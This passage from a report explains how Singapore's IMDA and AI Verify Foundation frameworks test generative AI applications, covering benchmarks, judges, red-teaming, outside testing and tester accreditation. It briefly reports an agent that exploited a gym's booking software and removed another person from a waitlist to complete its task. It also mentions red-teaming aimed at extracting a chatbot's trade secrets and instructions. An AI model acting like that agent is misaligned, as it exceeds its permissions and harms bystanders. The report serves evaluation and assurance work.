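The judge can also be wrong. Suppose it catches only 60% of the wrong answers and never flags a correct one. Twelve recorded failures would then mean about 20 real ones, a failure rate of 10%. IMDA also warns of the opposite problem, where a faulty judge gives an application a terrible score. It recommends starting with a small run and having experts check a sample of the judge's decisions.

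The model's training data may have included the questions and answers from public test sets. MMLU has been public since 2020, so a high score on it could partly reflect memorization. The bank's own questions are less likely to have this problem, as long as the bank doesn't publish them.

### Reading the failures and retesting

Even an accurate failure rate does not measure how serious the failures are. IMDA gives the example of an application that is 99% accurate but fails dangerously in the remaining 1% of cases. If one of the chatbot's wrong answers included another customer's balance, the bank should not launch it, however good the other 199 answers were.

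The bank should also look for patterns in the failures. If nine of the 12 concern fees that changed last month, the likely cause is an old price list. IMDA calls the next stage component testing. The tester examines the filters, instructions, document search and model separately, or removes one at a time to see what changes. Component testing can be worthwhile even after a good result, because a chatbot can retrieve the wrong document and still give the right answer.

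After the repair, the bank should rerun all 200 questions, because fixing one problem can cause another. It should also write new questions. Developers who have spent a week fixing 12 answers will probably get those 12 right, but that is little evidence that the application will answer other customers' questions correctly.

IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change, such as a new model or new instructions. A smaller set of tests is enough for scheduled reviews. If users' complaints reveal a subject that the tests missed, the company should add tests for it.

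### Red-teaming

Red-teaming can find problems that nobody anticipated and failures that appear only over a long conversation. In the original Moonshot, a tester opens a session and can send the same prompt to several applications at once, with a separate chat for each. The later version includes automated red-teaming agents that companies can adapt to their application.

The useful output is a record of the conversations that went wrong, which developers can examine and turn into new test prompts. Testers may also report how often the application responded acceptably, how often it refused, and how many turns passed before an unsafe reply. These figures depend heavily on the testers' skill and persistence.

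Red-teaming can include ordinary use of a model as well as deliberate attacks. In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs red-teaming exercises, brought together experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in language models. They found that bias was fairly common both in everyday use and under deliberate pressure. Gender bias was the most common kind, often in situations involving caregiving.

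### The joint test with Inspect

A government test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, showed in late 2024 how much a score can depend on the settings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government bodies that study and test AI, used both Moonshot and Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the work, which used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0), and a multilingual test (MMMLU).

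All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step on the mathematics problems. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the US got 96.4% and the UK 94.8%. The teams compared their code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on output length and extracted the final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

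On reading comprehension, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

F1 combines precision and completeness in one number. The UK and US scores differ by more than nine points, although the model and benchmark were the same. Each score's published margin of error was less than half a point, so a narrow margin does not make results from different set-ups comparable.

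Only the US institute ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

The exercise was about testing methods, and the network acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish good models. The exercise also didn't compare the two toolkits, because it reported scores by institute rather than by software. Still, it gives the bank a good reason to keep its settings with its results. A rise from 90% to 96% after an update could come from a better chatbot or from a higher limit on the length of its answers.

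### AILuminate and its Chinese version

The AILuminate benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium that also contributed to Moonshot. It tests whether a system responds to prompts about subjects such as violent crime, hate and self-harm without enabling or encouraging the harm. Moonshot includes 1,000 of its prompts, with 100 on each of nine subjects and 25 each on unqualified financial, medical, legal and electoral advice. The financial prompts are the most relevant to a bank, but a system could pass all 25 and still have a true failure rate of up to about 13%.

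The foundation has worked with MLCommons on a Chinese version of AILuminate. This is harder than translating the prompts because laws and views on what is offensive vary from place to place. IMDA recommends AILuminate to test for content that is harmful or illegal in a "Western context", so it is developing separate benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia.

The network's second joint test, which covered ten languages, had similar problems. Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, lists Moonshot and Inspect as the tools for the joint tests and AILuminate among the benchmarks for the second. It reports that the translations were imperfect, the scoring was inherently subjective and automated evaluation had limits. A Chinese benchmark therefore needs Chinese speakers to check both the prompts and the judge's decisions.

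### Testing agents

An agent that can refund a fee needs different tests from a chatbot that only explains the fee. IMDA released a second Starter Kit for such agents in October 2026. AsiaOne lists its four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and activity logs, then keep monitoring and retesting.

The logs are important because an agent can complete its task and cause harm on the way. IMDA's Ng Cher Pong gave the example of an agent in Australia that was told to book a gym class. Chee reports that the agent exploited a flaw in the gym's software and took another person off the waitlist. A test that checked only for a booking could have counted this as a success.

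*Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* had argued in February that tests of agents should examine the intermediate steps as well as the output. The new kit covers which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Singtel, and included case studies of different systems.

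If the bank's agent refunds the right amount to the right customer but opens three other people's accounts in the process, the customer will see nothing wrong. The bank could find the problem by checking the log against the agent's permissions. If the log records every account the agent opened, the bank can fail any run in which the agent opened one without a reason. It should not require a particular sequence of actions, since there may be several good ways to issue a refund.

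## Having an outside firm test the application

The bank can test its chatbot with its own staff, join the foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, or hire a firm that the foundation has accredited. In-house testing is the cheapest option, and nobody outside the bank needs access to its data. It may be enough if an employee checks every answer the tool gives. But the people who built a chatbot tend to test it with the questions they had in mind when they built it. Teo argued in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Preparing to Monitor the Impacts* that outside testers are independent, add to a company's own skills and help find its blind spots.

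The Sandbox is for companies that want help deciding what to test or whom to hire. In return, companies publish a description of the test, though not the results, according to IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). IMDA and the foundation should also learn something new from the application. This condition can't be very strict, since the 13 applications in the group presented in May 2026 included at least two customer-service chatbots.

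A bank that hires a firm directly can set its own scope and timetable and publish nothing, but it has to find the firm and pay the whole fee. Accreditation should make firms easier to find, and the bank could also meet an accredited firm through the Sandbox. Either way, the bank should first fix obvious faults, such as an old price list, so that the outside firm doesn't spend its hours on them.

### The pilot of early 2025

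The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran its tests between March and May 2025, provides the best evidence of what outside testing involves. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot brought together 17 organisations that had deployed a generative AI application and 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from 10 industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. About half the participants were based in Singapore, and the others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UK and the US.

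Sixteen of the applications were live, although seven of these were in beta or open only to a limited group. Twelve applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for outsiders. In 12 cases a person was involved in the workflow, for example a bank's relationship manager using emails the application had drafted.

Most organisations worried first about inaccurate or unreliable answers, then about breaking the rules of their industry or company, and then about harmful content. Their specific concerns varied a lot. Fourtitude, which provides a chatbot for public services in Malaysia, wanted to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities. MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, worried about unfair bias.

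Most testers used questions specific to the application. One had a language model write the questions from the document that a road-safety chatbot drew on. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications that outsiders could use. Several also did red-teaming. Vulcan, for example, tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal trade secrets and its own instructions.

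Testers used language models to judge the outputs in 14 of the 17 cases, people in 13, and fixed rules in 10, often in combination. The AI Verify Foundation reports that ten testers ran the tests on their own proprietary platforms, and the others used custom scripts and their existing libraries. Moonshot therefore probably played a small part in the testing.

### The four recommendations

The AI Verify Foundation's first recommendation is "Test what matters", which includes the choice of metric. The foundation gives the example of "faithfulness" scores. Some measure how much of an answer the source documents support, while others measure whether the documents contradict it. If the bank's chatbot invented a fee for a service that the price list doesn't mention, it would fail on the first kind of score and could pass on the second.

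The foundation also warns companies that suitable test data may not already exist. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding it. Historical records may need new labels from experts and may contain personal details that have to be removed, and many applications don't keep logs detailed enough for testers to reuse real conversations.

Another recommendation is to "look under the hood" by checking the steps inside an application as well as its final output. The last is to use language models as judges, but with caution. People can't review every answer from a busy application, but they need to check a judge's decisions before relying on it and keep monitoring it afterwards. Simple rules are sometimes cheaper and easier to explain than a language model judge.

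### Testing a hospital's summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, used an application built on a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. The application also recommended when the patient should have the next examination, following American guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe tested the application.

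The main risks were that the application would misread a fact or depart from the guidelines. The hospital hoped to eventually use the summaries without a person checking each one. It had been grading them with an open-source quality score, but wasn't sure that the score matched experts' judgment. A general score may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong number of polyps could make the whole summary useless.

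SoftServe measured separately whether the application extracted eight key facts correctly and whether its recommendation was right. The test data was about 100 anonymised reports from the hospital's records, for which medical experts supplied the correct answers. Python scripts evaluated the results, so these checks didn't need a language model as a judge. SoftServe had also turned the guidelines into code that could work out which recommendation followed from a given set of facts.

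The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy scores confidential, but the case study reports, among other findings, that the application sometimes made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. This can happen because several facts may support the same recommendation. For example, if one large polyp is enough to justify an early examination, miscounting the small ones may not change the recommendation. A tester who checked only the recommendation would have recorded a pass, even though the same mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation for another patient.

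The case study also reports that extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight together. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the facts extracted one at a time were themselves used as the reference answers. SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual cases, and the team did not get round to checking the reference answers for contradictions.

Even with a perfect score on 100 reports, the true error rate could have been as high as about 3.7%, based on the Wilson interval. The case study states that 100 documents can't capture the variety of real reports.

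### Hours, costs and missing scores

AI Verify Foundation's case study *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) covers an assistant for investigating possible money laundering. Resaro tested it on 400 case summaries, half of them ordinary English cases, a quarter in Mandarin and a quarter with deliberate errors such as negative ages. Resaro also sent 300 questions to the assistant's chatbot, including requests that broke the rules. All the data was artificial because no client data was available. Another case study, AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025), covers an assistant that helps bankers research investments.

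| Application | Test cases | Staff time | Direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | About 100 | About 30 hours | Minimal |
| Tookitaki | 700 | About 150 hours | About S$290, with free use of language models |
| Unique | 200 | 76 hours | $3.60 for the model |

Computing costs were trivial compared with the cost of staff time. The outside firm did most of the work in the Tookitaki and Unique tests, but the companies still had to prepare data and arrange access. Setting up access for the Unique test was harder than expected because both Unique and the testing firm had strict security. The bank will probably face some of the same work and difficulty, whichever firm it hires.

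None of the three case studies includes accuracy scores. QuantPi's results had low statistical significance because the sample was small. The participants also had nothing to compare the results with, so they could not say whether a score of 0.4 was good or bad.

The pilot's participants were volunteers, so they were probably more interested in testing than most companies. Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, usually with a few hundred test cases. Nobody compared the failure rates of tested and untested applications, or measured whether the tested ones failed less often afterwards. The pilot showed that outsiders can find specific faults in live applications, but not how much harm this prevents.

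Some participants evidently found outside testing worthwhile, since Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS all returned for a later round with different testing firms. Resaro reported that the same language model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on the prompt's structure and the subject-specific context.

### The Sandbox since July 2025

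The permanent Sandbox works in much the same way. The foundation tries to match each company with a suitable tester, and the tester runs the tests in its own computing environment or the company's. The application must be live or moving towards launch. Participants don't have to use the Starter Kit or Moonshot, but the organisers would like those who don't to explain why.

By May 2026 the Sandbox and the pilot had together covered 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The newest 13 included a voicebot for training medical students, an accounting app with autonomous agents, and an internal chatbot whose users switch between Thai and English.

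IMDA and the foundation don't charge for introductions or guidance, but the testing firm may charge for its work. At the launch, IMDA and the foundation said they were "working towards" paying part of that fee. The money would go to the company whose application was tested, and one of the criteria would be that the testing took place in Singapore. The foundation was still using the same wording in late 2026, so a company can't assume the money is available without asking.

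Regulators may take part, at least as observers, but a company can keep them out. The results stay with the company and its tester unless either asks to share them and the recipient agrees. This probably makes companies more willing to join.

Taking part does not bring regulatory certainty. The central bank could observe the test of our bank's chatbot, raise no objection, and later find that the chatbot broke its rules.

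### How AI TAP works

Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, explained the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) as a response to a question companies ask when the government encourages testing: "who can I trust as a tester?" In an announcement published by Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026), the foundation said there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm.

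AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The technical assessment compares the specific testing services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The other criteria cover the firm's track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore, its finances, its capacity to do the work, and whether its advertised services match its abilities. The programme is not intended for firms that sell testing software but no testing services.

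Applicants first have a short conversation with the foundation or fill in a questionnaire, then submit an application with supporting material. There are no fees. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal. That length seems about right for a field where a tester's methods can become outdated within a year.

Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and PwC Singapore were the first five firms to be accredited. According to AsiaOne, IMDA's Ng Cher Pong said accreditation recognises specific competencies and doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system. A firm that is good at testing chatbots, for example, may have little experience with agents.

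### What accreditation leaves out

The scheme covers technical testing within an agreed scope at a particular time. It excludes audits of how a company governs its AI, so an accredited firm could test the bank's chatbot thoroughly without asking who is responsible for it. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) announced a separate programme that covers part of AI governance. It offers accreditation for the international standard on managing AI and began in February 2025.

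The scope also excludes ongoing monitoring and later changes to the application, so the bank has to arrange any retests itself. It excludes risks from connecting to other companies' systems too, which could be a serious gap for an agent that issues refunds through an outside payment service, since the fault might appear only when the two systems interact.

The foundation says that accreditation does not guarantee a safe system, and that the company buying the test remains responsible for accepting the risk. Before signing a contract, the bank could usefully ask:

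- Which risks and types of application does the accreditation cover, and when does it expire?
- Where will the test data come from, and who will check the reference answers?
- If a language model scores the replies, how often does it agree with human experts?
- Will the test cover intermediate steps and connected systems, and what access does that require?
- How large is the margin of error likely to be, and what result would count as a failure?
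- Which later changes would make a new test necessary, and what would it cost?
- Does the firm have other business with the bank or with the supplier of its model?

### Resaro's two roles

All five accredited firms had tested applications in the pilot. Together they took part in nine of the pilot's 17 tests and nine of the 13 in the later Sandbox group, so the foundation already knew most of them well. Resaro is also a premier member of the foundation and has a vote on the committee that advises it. The foundation therefore takes advice from Resaro while accrediting both Resaro and its competitors.

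The foundation calls the accreditation process "independent", but it does not say in its description of the scheme or its FAQ who decides on applications, or set out rules there for applications from premier members. It thanked industry partners in a notice on its *News* page for their feedback in shaping the scheme. Firms that help write the criteria could favor the methods they already use, even with good intentions. The foundation also has a reason to want many accredited firms, because it is trying to build up the market and introduces these firms to customers.

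None of this shows that Resaro received special treatment. The committee's role is mostly advisory, and Resaro's work in the pilot is the kind of experience an accreditor should look for. Because there are no fees, the foundation also doesn't earn money by approving applicants.

The main argument for the arrangement is that a new market has few qualified firms. The foundation says that technical testing services are in short supply, and the firms that know enough to advise on the criteria are often the ones that will apply. *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary of a UK government plan by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports a similar shortage in the UK, where AI assurance providers have difficulty finding qualified people.

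Under Britain's plan, the national accreditation body, UKAS, would accredit firms. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, UKAS would assess whether they are impartial as well as competent and consistent. Impartiality is not a heading in AI TAP's published criteria. But the British plan depends on global technical standards that are still few and narrow, and Singapore has the advantage that its scheme is already running.

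The shortage of testers is a good explanation for why the same names keep appearing, but not for the lack of published safeguards. The foundation could name the people who make the decisions and keep Resaro's representative out of any discussion of the scheme without losing any qualified testers.
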